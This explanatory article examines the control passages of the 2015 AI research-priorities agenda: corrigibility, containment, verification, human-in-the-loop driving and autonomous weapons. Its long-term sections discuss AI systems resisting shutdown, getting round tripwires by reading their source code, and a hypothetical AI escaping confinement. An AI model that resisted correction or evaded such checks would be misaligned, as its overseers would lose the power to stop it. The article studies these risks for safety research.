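# Control and human oversight in the 2015 research priorities for robust and beneficial AI

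## The document, its authors and the open letter

*Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence* (2015) is a twelve-page list of research topics. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, the AI-risk researcher Daniel Dewey and the physicist Max Tegmark drafted it to accompany a public letter on artificial intelligence (AI), which thousands of people signed. The topics range from labour-market forecasts and lawsuits over self-driving cars to mathematical proofs about software. Two passages concern control, by which the authors mean people's ability to correct an AI system after it starts operating.

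The second of those passages matters most for later work on AI safety. In it Russell, Dewey and Tegmark write that a capable system with a task to finish would have a reason to avoid shutdown or alteration, and call systems that lack this tendency *corrigible*. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small nonprofit in Berkeley, had introduced the word with Stuart Armstrong of Oxford about three months earlier, in October 2014. They acknowledged in MIRI's announcement of the work, *New paper* (2014), that none of the designs they examined met all their requirements. Their paper was due to be presented at a workshop on AI and ethics. The priorities document brought the idea to a much larger readership, first through the letter and then through *AI Magazine*, published by the main American AI society, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence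 (AAAI).

Hardly anyone worked on such questions at the time. In MIRI's *An Astounding Year* (2015), Nate Soares wrote that fewer than five people were working full-time in mid-2014 on AI alignment, the problem of getting an AI system's goals to match what people want. Soares, who helped coin the term and was by then MIRI's director, was writing just before a fundraiser, when a sharp contrast with the past would help raise money. But the charity evaluator GiveWell came to much the same view in *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015), writing that mainstream computer scientists had paid little attention to the risks of advanced AI before the letter.

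### The authors and the Puerto Rico conference

Russell is a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, and wrote the standard AI textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, with Peter Norvig of Google. Dewey was a research fellow on machine superintelligence at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and had previously been at Google, Intel and Carnegie Mellon University. Tegmark is a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and president of the Future of Life Institute, which published the letter. A footnote on the first page credits János Kramár and Richard Mallah, both of Tegmark's institute, with "major input". The document may also appear under Dewey's name alone, because the Oxford Martin School catalogued it as Dewey (2015), *Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence*.

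The Future of Life Institute's founders launched it at MIT in May 2014, according to the institute's *Our history*. One of the five founders was Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who had already helped to start the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, England. AI was one of several concerns for the new institute, and CSER's *A new existential risk reduction organisation has launched in Cambridge, Massachusetts* (2014) gives the institute's mission as support for "research and initiatives for safeguarding life".

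The institute's first large event was a conference called "The Future of AI: Opportunities and Challenges", held in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January 2015. About 80 people attended, according to the institute's newsletter (Conn, 2015, *2015: An Amazing Year in Review*). Tallinn, the institute and CSER funded the conference and helped organize it. The scientific committee had eleven members, most from mainstream AI: Russell and Norvig, all three founders of the AI company DeepMind, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, and Francesca Rossi, president of the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence.

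The organizers explain in the Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) that they admitted no press and promised not to share anyone's statements without permission. The public record of what participants thought about control is therefore limited to a programme and some speakers' slides. The programme had four themes, each with an overview talk and a three-hour session.

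- The economic effects of AI, with an overview by the MIT economist Erik Brynjolfsson.
- Law and ethics, introduced by the legal scholar Ryan Calo.
- How and when people might create human-level AI, introduced by Richard Sutton of the University of Alberta.
- The long-term future of AI, introduced by Russell.

The session on the last theme, "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?", came closest to the subject of control. Its questions on the programme included whether people could contain a very capable system and whether "friendly AI" was feasible. The speakers were the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the Cornell computer scientist Bart Selman, Tallinn and Elon Musk. No session had shutdown in its title, but the people who had coined "corrigible" were there. Soares, Armstrong and Eliezer Yudkowsky are in the group photograph, and their co-author Benja Fallenstein has an entry in the attendee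 booklet, the Future of Life Institute's *The Future of AI* (2015).

Drafting of the priorities document had probably begun by 27 November 2014, five weeks before the San Juan conference, because one item in its bibliography has that access date. The letter was also already in circulation at the meeting, according to an entry on the Future of Humanity Institute's website (2015). The conference seems to have supplied comments and signatures for a text that already existed in some form, so Conn is only partly right to call the document the "key product of the conference".

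The acknowledgments footnote names seventeen people who gave feedback, and "many others". Six of the seventeen sat on the conference's scientific committee: Brynjolfsson, Horvitz, Rossi, Selman, Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and Murray Shanahan of Imperial College London. The footnote also names Thomas Dietterich, then president of the AAAI; Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran MIRI; and Bill Hibbard, whose work Russell, Dewey and Tegmark cite three times in the passage on corrigible systems. It shows that prominent AI researchers had seen the text before most people had, though not who approved of which paragraph.

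### Five texts that are easy to confuse

The letter has the same title as the list, with the words "An Open Letter" added at the end, and is about a page long. The Future of Life Institute announced it on 11 January 2015 in Galef (2015), *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter*. The copy now online, the institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), is dated 28 October 2015, which cannot be the date of first publication. The signatories call for more research on making AI "robust and beneficial" and refer to the attached list for examples. They do not mention shutdown, corrigibility or superintelligence, which are covered only in the list.

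The priorities document is the attachment to the open letter. The PDF is marked "Last updated January 23, 2015", twelve days after the letter became public, so the earliest signatories signed an earlier version.

The third text, the Future of Life Institute's *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI* (2016), is a longer companion to the priorities document. Its compilers reused most of that document, often word for word, and added dozens of research questions, so the survey is 27 pages long before the references. They address "potential grantees", meaning applicants to the grants programme that followed the conference, and they thank Dewey, Russell and Tegmark for the separate priorities document. The survey's web page is dated 25 January 2016, although the appeal to grantees suggests that much of the text is older. The letter's signatories did not endorse the added material,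 which includes a subsection called "Corrigibility and Domesticity" and several pages on confining an AI system.

The journal version, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2015), appeared in the winter issue of *AI Magazine*, published in December. The editor reprinted the letter near the front of the same issue as *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence: An Open Letter* (2015). In February 2016 the three authors posted a copy of the article on the preprint server arXiv under the same title (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016).

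The authors made small changes between versions. In January 2015 they asked how armed forces should fit autonomous weapons into the chain of command so that responsibility would "be distributed"; in the magazine they asked how it could "remain associated with specific human actors", a firmer demand. In the conclusion of the 2016 copy they also reject the label "anti-AI", which someone had evidently applied to the agenda in the meantime. The two passages on control barely changed between the January PDF and the 2016 copy, so either will do for most purposes.

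The number of signatures a text reports for the open letter is a fair guide to the text's age. On the day of the announcement, CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) reported that over 70 AI scientists and safety researchers had signed. The editor of *AI Magazine* reported nearly 7,000 signatures by press time, and Russell and his co-authors gave the figure as over 8,000 in the 2016 copy. The counter on the institute's current page shows 11,251, but the paragraph below it still gives "over 8,000".

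These totals are a poor measure of expert opinion because, according to the magazine's editor, the signatories included filmmakers, artists and health-care workers as well as computer scientists. The names near the top of the list are more informative. Russell is first, followed by Dietterich, Horvitz, Selman and Rossi. Yann LeCun, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, three leading figures in neural networks, appear not far below.

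### How the document is laid out

After a page of introduction, Russell, Dewey and Tegmark divide the research into short-term work, on systems in use or close to it, and long-term work, on possible systems that would surpass people at most cognitive tasks.

- **Short-term priorities**
  - the economic impact of AI
  - law and ethics
  - computer science for robust AI: verification, validity, security, **control**
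- **Long-term priorities**
  - verification, validity, security, **control**

Control appears under the same name in both the short-term and long-term sections, but the contents differ a good deal. The short-term passage is two brief paragraphs, mostly about vehicles and weapons. The long-term passage takes up more than a page and includes corrigible systems. Economics and law have no long-term counterpart in the outline.

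### Agents, utility functions and superintelligence

The long-term passage assumes some vocabulary that was ordinary among the authors' colleagues and is less so elsewhere.

In the document, an *agent* is a system that perceives and acts in some environment. Chess programs and self-driving cars both fit this definition. GiveWell's staff describe more exactly the kind of agent that worries people. It identifies the actions open to it, uses a model of the world to estimate what each would lead to, scores the results, and picks an action with the highest or nearly the highest score.

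The scoring rule is the *utility function*. It assigns a number to every outcome, and an idealized agent chooses the action with the highest average utility, weighting each outcome by its probability. Suppose a delivery robot's utility is the number of parcels it delivers. A fast road gives it a 90% chance of delivering ten parcels and a 10% chance of ending in a ditch and delivering none. A slow road guarantees eight. The fast road scores 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9 and the slow road scores 8, so the robot takes the fast road. The owner may care a lot about the ditch, but the calculation counts only parcels delivered. If the owner wants to switch the robot off halfway through its round, the calculation counts that only as undelivered parcels.

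Few real systems contain an explicit utility function. The survey's compilers therefore describe preferences from the outside. A system that does very well by some measure can be described as preferring to do well by it, whether or not its designers intended the preference or the software represents it anywhere. It is also uncertain whether advanced AI will take the form of agents, and GiveWell's staff think it plausible that powerful tools that do not choose actions as agents do will come first. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark limit their argument about shutdown to systems that pick whichever actions best serve the completion of their task.

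The usual definition of *superintelligence* is Bostrom's: a system "smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". The *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* (2014), one of several MIRI reports that the priorities document cites, uses this definition. The computers that beat the best people at chess and the quiz show *Jeopardy!* well before 2015 don't qualify, because each excelled in only one field. The survey's compilers note that no dramatic danger had come of those wins.

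An *intelligence explosion*, an idea the mathematician I. J. Good described in 1965, is one fast way of reaching that level. Once AI systems can do AI research, they can build AI systems that are better at it, and from then on machines account for most of the progress. In 2015, nobody knew how quickly this would go if it happened. GiveWell's staff cited chess as a reason for doubt, since chess programs took decades to go from the level of a good tournament player to beating everyone.

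The argument about shutdown requires only an agent that pursues a task and can foresee that it won't finish the task if someone turns it off. Even a planner with fairly modest abilities could therefore have an incentive to avoid being turned off. Superintelligence would make such an agent much harder to overrule, and an intelligence explosion would leave people less time to notice the problem.

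## Control as the fourth heading, beside verification, validity and security

Russell, Dewey and Tegmark open the technical part of their priorities document with a warning from Weld and Etzioni's *The First Law of Robotics (a call to arms)* (1994) that "society will reject autonomous agents" unless somebody finds a credible way to make them safe. Four headings follow, each for a different way a system can fail to do what people want.

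| Heading | Aim of the research | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Proof that a system has the formal properties its designers wanted | "Did I build the system right?" |
| Validity | A system that meets its formal requirements without "unwanted behaviors and consequences" | "Did I build the right system?" |
| Security | Prevention of "intentional manipulation by unauthorized parties" | None |
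| Control | Ways for people to keep "meaningful human control" of a system once it is running | "OK, I built the system wrong, can I fix it?" |

"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" has no question for security in either the January 2015 version or the 2016 copy. The longer survey adds one: "How can I prevent unauthorized access?" This question is narrower than the definition of security, since somebody could mislead a robot by tampering with a road sign without gaining access to the robot.

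The definition of control is also broader than its question, which is about fixing a system that somebody built wrong. A driver who takes the wheel of a self-driving car that is working as intended has control over it but isn't fixing anything. The question is closer than the definition to the subject of the long-term passage.

### Boehm's two questions

The questions for verification and validity are old ones in software engineering. The textbook *Requirements Engineering for Software and Systems* credits them to Barry Boehm, who in 1984 phrased them as "am I building the product right?" and "am I building the right product?" Boehm had already written about the subject in a 1979 conference paper, *Guidelines for verifying and validating software requirements and design specifications*.

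Verification compares a product with its requirements. Validation, the usual engineering word for what Russell, Dewey and Tegmark call validity, includes checking the requirements themselves. In its software handbook, NASA describes validation as making sure that engineers have defined the right behaviours.

Russell, Dewey and Tegmark do not cite Boehm, presumably because his pair of questions had long been widely known. They did change the tense, however. Boehm's questions suit people in the middle of a project, whereas "did I build" puts the project in the past and leaves room to ask what to do if the answer is no. They added that further question, the one for control, which Boehm's pair does not include.

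Engineers had been repairing software after release for decades. They could assume repair was possible, because an ordinary program can't influence whether its owner replaces it. Treating the possibility of repair as a research problem on a par with proofs and requirements was new.

Verification and validation methods were also inadequate for autonomous machines by then. *Groundwork for AGI safety engineering*, an essay on the safety of general-purpose AI, quotes a 2010 report in which the US Air Force said it was possible to certify only "relatively low levels of autonomy" because suitable methods were lacking.

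### Assumptions φ and requirements ψ

A verification theorem, as Russell, Dewey and Tegmark write it, has the form "If environment satisfies assumptions φ then behavior satisfies requirements ψ."

Suppose the delivery robot's engineers want to prove ψ, the property that it never hits a stationary obstacle. The robot travels at 2 metres per second. Its camera picks up any obstacle 1.5 metres ahead, it needs 0.2 seconds to react, and its brakes slow it by 2 metres per second every second. It covers 0.4 metres before it starts to brake and another 2² / (2 × 2) = 1 metre while braking. It therefore stops after 1.4 metres, 10 centimetres short of the obstacle, which proves ψ.

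The figures for the camera and the brakes are part of φ. On ice, the brakes might slow the robot by only 0.5 metres per second every second. It then needs 2² / (2 × 0.5) = 4 metres to stop, and it hits the obstacle. The proof is still correct, but it applies only to streets with good grip.

The best example of a verified program in "Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" is seL4, an operating-system kernel (the core program that manages a computer's hardware), which researchers checked mathematically against a formal specification. A kernel runs on a known machine, but a robot may work in places, such as streets, that its designer knows only in part. The paper describes this as perhaps the most salient difference between verifying ordinary software and verifying AI. One remedy is to prove that the robot acts correctly given what it knows, which avoids having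 to model the street.

Systems that learn are even harder to verify. Learning theory offers guarantees of the form "with probability at least 1 − δ, the error is at most ε", but mostly for simple, rather unrealistic settings, and even there they require enormous amounts of data. The survey suggests that good software engineering practice might eventually give more confidence than proofs.

Russell, Dewey and Tegmark describe two ways a verified system can still do harm. The assumption φ may be false, or the system may meet the requirement ψ and people may dislike the result. They illustrate the second with an example from Russell and Norvig's textbook. A robot vacuum cleaner is told to clean up as much dirt as possible, when its designer should have asked for a clean floor. It will repeatedly dump the dirt from its container onto the floor and clean it up again.

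The two problems can also combine. Suppose that ψ requires the robot to wait at the door until the customer confirms receipt by phone, and φ includes a working phone network. The rule does no harm while the network is up, but if the network goes down, the robot could block a fire exit all night and still meet its requirement.

Better proofs do not correct a bad requirement ψ. Proving that a requirement leads to good behaviour would take a formal definition of good behaviour, which would be another requirement that might be wrong. The authors add that specification errors are ubiquitous and that a correct specification can be harder to write than correct code. Anca Dragan of Berkeley touched on the same difficulty when she said, in remarks that the Future of Life Institute published, that everyone wants safe systems and that the more interesting question is what people mean by "safe".

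Weld and Etzioni had looked for a way to write better requirements. In one of their examples a robot fills a pothole as instructed but leaves a steamroller and an oil slick on a busy highway. In another, a software agent frees disk space by deleting irreplaceable files. They proposed general constraints to go with every task:

- *Dont-disturb*: if a stated condition is true at the start, the agent may never make it false. The condition might be that each file either still exists or has a backup on tape.
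- *Restore*: the agent may break the condition along the way but should put things right by the end, as when it decompresses a file to search it. The task takes priority if the two conflict.

When the agent's planning program considers an action that would break a dont-disturb constraint, it looks for a way to prevent the damage, such as backing up the file first. If it finds none, it drops the action. But Weld and Etzioni could guarantee this only for an agent with complete and correct information, in a world that only the agent changes. Their guarantee therefore also depends on assumptions φ, which no real street satisfies. They listed weakening these assumptions as an open problem.

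### Control when φ or ψ is wrong

Control is for the errors that remain after work on verification, validity and security. An operator who sees the delivery robot sliding on ice can stop it without having foreseen the ice or knowing which assumption failed. Likewise, if the robot keeps redelivering one parcel, the operator can stop it, and engineers can correct its objective before it goes back to work. Under the other three headings, designers have to anticipate a problem in some form before the robot goes out.

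Security deals with deliberate manipulation. A thief could steal a parcel by sending the robot a false address, even if the robot drives perfectly and has a sensible objective. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark note that security depends heavily on verification, because many break-ins exploit bugs. They also warn that verification is only as strong as the assumptions behind the specification, so errors in φ can weaken security too.

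Control also depends on somebody noticing the problem in time, the command reaching the robot, and the robot obeying it. Stopping the robot must also limit the harm, and it does little if the robot has already knocked somebody over.

Weld and Etzioni are an odd source to cite on human control, because their scheme ranks dont-disturb constraints above human orders. They based this ranking on the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov's First Law, which forbids a robot to harm people and takes precedence over obedience. Their agent would refuse an order to free disk space if the only way to do so was to delete valuable files without a backup. This is sensible if the constraint is right, but if it is wrong, the agent will refuse the orders of someone who has noticed the error. Such an error was a real possibility, since Weld and Etzioni themselves asked whether these constraints were the right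 way to represent harm.

### Hard cases between the headings

An intruder who forges the operator's stop command could halt a whole fleet of robots. This falls under the definition of security because an unauthorized party is deliberately manipulating the system. But the stop command exists for control, and the more readily a robot obeys such commands, the easier it is to sabotage. Requiring a password would make it harder for an intruder to stop the robot, but also harder for a passer-by who sees it heading for a child. Engineers therefore have to design for control and security together. They also have to decide who counts as authorized before they can apply the definition of security.

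Russell, Dewey and Tegmark discuss faulty objectives under validity and resistance to shutdown under control. A robot that resists correction because its objective was wrong might seem to belong under validity, since it meets its formal requirements but behaves in a way that nobody wanted. A stronger reason for separating the two is that the resistance does not come from any particular mistake. Almost any task gives a capable system some reason to avoid shutdown, so a designer who had fixed the parcel-counting objective would still face the problem. One could also separate them by timing, with validity as the designers' work beforehand and control as the operators' work afterwards, but this doesn't quite succeed because a robot will accept correction later only if its designers arranged for it earlier.

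A proof that a stop command always works is easier to classify. Suppose engineers prove that a robot halts within a second of receiving a genuine stop command, provided that its brakes have power. This theorem has the usual φ and ψ form, and its subject is control. Verification is a method, and control is one of the things people may want to verify. The priorities document already mentioned, under verification, rigorously demonstrating that a system cannot take certain kinds of action. The survey added a pointer from that sentence to its subsection on corrigibility, which suggests that its compilers saw the connection.

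Carey and Everitt (2023) proved a theorem of this sort in *Human Control*. They formally defined "shutdown instructability", a variant of corrigibility, and showed that it implies appropriate shutdown behaviour, retention of human autonomy and avoidance of harm to the user. Someone still has to show that a real system fits the definition. Validity also remains a concern for the delivery robot, because a robot that halts within a second of every command will do so even when it is on a tram track.

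In a later talk, *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark gives verification a much larger role. He thinks people are closer to building superintelligence than to knowing how to control it. He proposes extracting what a neural network has learned into ordinary code, formally verifying the code and using it instead of the network. He reports a 96% success rate for verification. If the method worked for very capable systems, it would remove many bugs, but the theorems would still have a φ and a ψ, and people would still need a way to correct the system when either was wrong.

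### Containment and automatic shutdown

Russell, Dewey and Tegmark link the headings of validity, control and security in a passage on long-term security. They write that if researchers fail to solve validity and control, people could still build "containers" for AI systems that might behave badly in less controlled environments. A fenced test yard would be a container for the delivery robot. If no container works for AI systems in general, they suggest that designers develop a particular system and its container together, so that they can adapt each to the other's strengths and weaknesses.

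Containment is therefore a fallback for control, much as control is a fallback for validity. It fits rather awkwardly under security, because "Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" defines security by reference to unauthorized parties, while a container protects people from the system itself. To include containment, the paper extends the idea of an attack to cover attacks from "within" a system.

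The survey treats containment as more than a fallback. It recommends that researchers use additional safeguards while studying and testing any potential superintelligence, even if validity and control seem to be solved. This is the better rule because believing that validity is solved means trusting a particular set of assumptions φ and requirements ψ, and these can be wrong, as the delivery robot's engineers found when the street froze.

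In the same part of the survey, the compilers discuss "tripwires", alarms that go off when a system seems to be leaving its container, and ask what automatic steps should follow to shut it down safely. A few pages later, under control, they reprint the passage on corrigible systems. Shutdown thus appears under two headings, but the aims differ. A tripwire is supposed to shut a system down whether or not it cooperates, so the designers have to plan for a system that resists, while research on corrigibility aims at a system that does not oppose shutdown at all. The compilers give a reason not to rely on tripwires alone, which is that a system with access to the tripwires' source code might find a way around them.

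### The four headings in *Life 3.0*

In *Life 3.0*, Tegmark (2017) explained the headings to general readers using examples of accidents, most of which involved computer systems that hardly anyone would call AI. He called validity "validation", which is the standard term.

His examples of failed verification include the Ariane 5 rocket, which exploded 37 seconds into its flight in 1996 because its software was handling a number too large for the 16 bits allotted to it. His example for validation is the "flash crash" of May 2010, when share prices swung wildly for about half an hour. The trading programs had no bugs, but they relied on assumptions (φ in the notation of the priorities document) that had stopped being true, such as that a share was worth one cent if the exchange's computer reported that price.

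Tegmark describes control as a human operator's ability to monitor a system and change its behaviour if necessary. The car ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left Zeebrugge in 1987 with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. The captain had no warning light to show that the doors were open. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, operators thought a light showed that a valve was closed, but it showed only that a signal to close the valve had been sent.

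People in these cases lacked information or misread what they had, and none of the machines resisted correction. Control in this chapter is therefore largely a matter of good communication between people and machines, much as in the short-term passage of the 2015 research priorities. Tegmark discusses a machine that resists its makers only in the next chapter, outside his account of the four headings. He imagines an AI called Prometheus whose goal is to help humanity flourish as fast as possible, and argues that it would probably try to escape confinement because its makers' supervision slows it down.

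Some of the accidents also involve more than one heading. Tegmark puts a fatal Tesla crash of May 2016 under validation, because the car's software relied on two bad assumptions: that the white side of a truck's trailer was part of the bright sky, and that the driver was paying attention and would intervene if something went wrong. The second assumption is about control. Human supervision was part of φ, so when it failed, the assurance that depended on it also failed. In the North American blackout of 2003, which affected about 55 million people, a failure of verification deprived people of control when a software bug kept an alarm from alerting operators in an Ohio control room.

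### Shutdown as an engineering property

Russell, Dewey and Tegmark listed control with the other three headings, which made shutdown something that engineers can specify, test and assign to a team. People who disagree about what a delivery robot should do, or about whether superintelligence will exist, can still agree that the robot should stop when its operator tells it to. Engineers can also measure how well it stops by sending a thousand stop commands on wet and dry streets and timing the results, whereas nobody has a comparable test for good values.

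The drawback of giving control its own heading is that it separates control from value learning, which "Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" places under long-term validity. The paper expresses doubt that anyone can write down human preferences for a system that acts across many domains, and points out how hard it would be to create a utility function that covers an entire body of law. It therefore suggests systems that learn values while running. One method is *inverse reinforcement learning*, in which a system observes someone's behaviour and infers what that person wants.

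For a system of this kind, a stop command is more behaviour to learn from. A robot that is unsure what its operator wants could treat the command as evidence that it is doing something wrong, and stop for that reason. Correcting the robot and teaching it values would then be a single process, which is easy to miss when they are listed under separate headings. The survey came close to this idea when it asked, under control, whether high uncertainty could be an effective safety mechanism. Tegmark (2017), in *Friendly AI*, an excerpt from *Life 3.0*, still treated goal alignment as a separate subject.

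There is still a good argument for keeping them apart. Inferences about what people want are unreliable. In an example on the Future of Life Institute's website, an AI watches a firefighter run into a burning building and save a baby. It might conclude that she values the baby's life enough to risk her own safety, or that she was freezing and wanted to warm up. A robot that makes mistakes like this could also misread a stop command, for example by deciding that the operator pressed the button by accident. If stopping depends on what the robot has learned about its operator, one bad inference can corrupt both the objective and the safeguard.

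This argument seems decisive for a delivery robot, because a switch that cuts power to the wheels is cheap and works whatever the robot has learned. It is much weaker for a system that can foresee a shutdown and prevent it. A separate switch will then work reliably only if the system has no reason to interfere with it, and that depends on the system's objectives, which come under validity.

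## Short-term control: vehicles, weapons and human supervision

Russell, Dewey and Tegmark cover short-term control in five sentences of *Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence*. They write that some form of meaningful human control "may be desirable" for certain safety-critical systems, especially vehicles and weapons, and that keeping it will take technical work. They describe automated vehicles as a test-bed for ways of granting control, and the transition between automatic and human driving as a promising research topic. They end by asking when control should pass to a person in teams of people and computers, and how to reserve human judgment for "the highest-value decisions".

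The phrase "may be desirable" is cautious, given that the paper defines the whole heading as enabling meaningful human control over AI systems. The caution makes sense because an airbag, for example, has to inflate before anyone could approve it. For other machines, whether human control is desirable depends on what the person would add and whether they could add it in time.

### In the loop and on the loop

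*Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* mentions humans "in the loop" and "on the loop" without defining either term. A human in the loop must approve a given step before the machine can take it. A human on the loop watches the machine act by itself and can step in.

A delivery robot has a human in the loop if it waits at every kerb until its operator clears it to cross. The human is on the loop if the robot crosses by itself while the operator watches a video feed and can press a stop button. The two arrangements differ most when the operator does nothing. If the operator falls asleep, the first robot stays at the kerb and the second keeps crossing roads. The same happens if the video link fails, unless the second robot is designed to stop when it loses contact.

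Russell, Dewey and Tegmark here cite *Natural human role in supervising complex control systems* (2009), by Henry Hexmoor, Brian McLaughlan and Gaurav Tuli, and *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (2000), by Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens. The model in the 2000 paper applies ten levels of automation to four functions. A machine can therefore rank high for one function and low for another, a difference that a single label such as "autonomous" hides.

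The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) similarly divides weapons by function, describing their "critical functions" as acquiring, tracking, selecting and attacking targets. A gun might acquire and track targets unaided but leave a soldier to choose the target and decide whether to fire. Saying that this gun has a human in the loop is incomplete without specifying which functions the human controls.

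### Handing a car back to its driver

Suppose a car is driving itself at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) when it detects a stationary lorry 150 metres ahead. It sounds an alarm, asks the driver to take over and holds its speed until the driver has control. The driver then brakes, slowing the car by 6 metres per second every second. Braking takes 30² / (2 × 6) = 75 metres. The car covers the other 75 metres in 2.5 seconds, so it hits the lorry if the driver takes longer than that to regain control.

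| Time to regain control | Distance covered before braking | Distance needed to stop | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 60 m | 135 m | Stops 15 m short of the lorry |
| 4 seconds | 120 m | 195 m | Hits the lorry at about 84 km/h |
| 10 seconds | 300 m | 375 m | Hits the lorry at 108 km/h, before the driver has control |

These times are assumptions chosen for the arithmetic. The cutoff is (150 − 75) / 30 = 2.5 seconds. The driver has the same pedals and authority in every row, but a driver who needs longer than 2.5 seconds cannot use them to prevent the crash and so has only nominal control in that situation.

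Engineers can change which handovers are feasible. At half the speed, braking takes just under 19 metres and the driver has about 8.75 seconds, three and a half times as long. Sensors that detect the lorry at 375 metres would give the ten-second driver enough time at full speed. The car could also start braking when it sounds the alarm. It would then not rely on the driver in the emergency, and could reserve handovers for slower problems, such as a police officer waving traffic onto the wrong side of the road. "Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" calls for this sort of technical work, and the results are measurable.

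Besides having enough time, the driver has to understand why the alarm is sounding. Article 36 (2014), a British group that campaigns on weapons, gives the example of a person who presses a "fire button" every time a light comes on, with no other information. This person is in the loop, since the weapon cannot fire otherwise, but a wire between the light and the trigger would do the same job. More time would not help, because the person would still not know why the light had come on.

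The fire button also shows why it matters which decisions reach a person. Suppose one operator supervises 20 delivery robots, and each sends six requests for help an hour. The operator gets 120 requests an hour, or one every 30 seconds. If a careful answer takes a minute, the operator must either leave half the requests unanswered or skim them all, much like someone who only presses a fire button.

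A sensible rule would rank a robot's requests for help by the value of the operator's answer, which is roughly the reduction in the chance of a mistake multiplied by the cost of the mistake. Suppose a robot choosing which neighbour to leave a parcel with is wrong 20% of the time, the operator would be wrong 5% of the time, and a mistake costs €10. The operator's answer is worth 0.15 × €10 = €1.50. If the robot misjudges a tram crossing 1% of the time, the operator would misjudge it 0.1% of the time, and a mistake costs €50,000, the answer is worth 0.009 × €50,000 = €450. A robot programmed to ask whenever it is unsure would use the operator's time on the parcel, even though the operator's answer about the tram crossing is worth more.

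The examples so far assume a machine that hands over control when its designers intended and stops when its operator tells it to. The car may warn the driver too late or too vaguely, but nothing in its software acts to prevent the driver from taking over. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark drop this assumption only in their long-term passage, which discusses systems that have a reason to resist correction.

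### What "meaningful human control" means for weapons

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate on autonomous weapons. The three authors cite the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) for the technical work needed to keep human control meaningful. Their bibliography gives the title of a UNIDIR project with several publications. The one that deals with the phrase is *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014), a nine-page discussion paper for diplomats that contains no engineering.

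UNIDIR credits Article 36 with coining the phrase "meaningful human control". Others had already written about "human control" of weapons, including the US Department of Defense in a 2012 directive. Article 36 added "meaningful" to emphasise the quality of the control, and specified that it meant control over each individual attack. Many people who took up the phrase left that part out. UNIDIR warned that this would cause misunderstandings, because control over a weapon system, over its critical functions and over each attack are different demands.

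Russell, Dewey and Tegmark also don't specify what control consists of. Their definition refers to control over "an AI system after it begins to operate", which for a car could mean choosing the destination, approving each manoeuvre or just being able to stop. The driver in the ten-second row can choose the destination but can't stop the car.

"Control" is ambiguous too. It can mean that an operator monitors the weapon and makes every critical decision, above all the decision to attack. It can also mean that people have enough control if they design the weapon well and make sure it works reliably and predictably, with nobody in the loop for each attack. The second meaning would count as control much of what the 2015 paper puts under verification. It also removes the person who could notice that an assumption had failed, and the need for such a person was the main reason to give control a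 separate heading.

UNIDIR asks how anyone could control a weapon when the enemy has jammed its communications, or when two sides with similar technology fight faster than people can follow. One answer is to set limits in advance on where and for how long the weapon may operate. There are precedents for this. For example, the Hague Convention of 1907 limited the active life of unanchored sea mines. But armies have often used weapons in places their designers never planned for, and a weapon with a time limit might restart itself when the time runs out. It would also be hard to check that a weapon out of radio range had stopped.

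Limits set in advance depend on predictability, and UNIDIR distinguishes between predicting what a weapon does and predicting what happens as a result. A commander may correctly predict that a weapon will fire at any vehicle of a certain shape but still be surprised by the outcome if a school bus of that shape drives past. In the notation of the priorities document, the weapon meets its requirement ψ, but the commander was wrong about which vehicles would be on the street.

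UNIDIR suggests that "meaningful human control" may not need a precise definition, since the laws of war already include undefined terms such as "unnecessary suffering". Diplomats and courts may manage without one because they can settle cases as they arise, but an engineer can't test whether a system keeps human control meaningful without knowing what would count as failure. A strict definition also has a drawback. UNIDIR cites the analyst Paul Scharre's observation that many existing and uncontroversial weapons would fail one set of minimum standards proposed in 2014. Air-defence systems such as Iron Dome are highly automatic, and few people had objected to them.

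### Who is responsible for an autonomous weapon

"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" discusses weapons mainly under law and ethics, several pages before it covers control as a computer science problem. The law and ethics discussion asks how "meaningful human control" over weapons should be defined. The later discussion treats the definition as settled and calls for technical work to maintain such control, so the engineers' work depends on how lawyers define the term.

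"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" also asks whether autonomous weapons can comply with humanitarian law, whether anyone could define autonomy precisely enough for a ban, whether the ban would be enforceable, and whether the weapons might start "accidental" battles or wars. On humanitarian law, it cites an article about institutional arrangements in environmental treaties. This must be a mistake, perhaps made because the article's title begins with "Autonomous". The error remains in the published version, which suggests that reviewers did not look closely at this part of the bibliography.

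The wording on responsibility changed from "be distributed" in January 2015 to "remain associated with specific human actors" in the published *Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence*. The first wording would allow an army to divide responsibility among the programmer, manufacturer, commander and operator until no one has much of it. The second rules that out, and "remain" implies that particular people hold the responsibility now and could lose it.

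The revision is an improvement, but an army could satisfy it too easily by making the person at the fire button formally responsible for every shot, even if that person had no real way of preventing a bad attack. The new wording works only together with the demand for meaningful control, a phrase that neither version defines.

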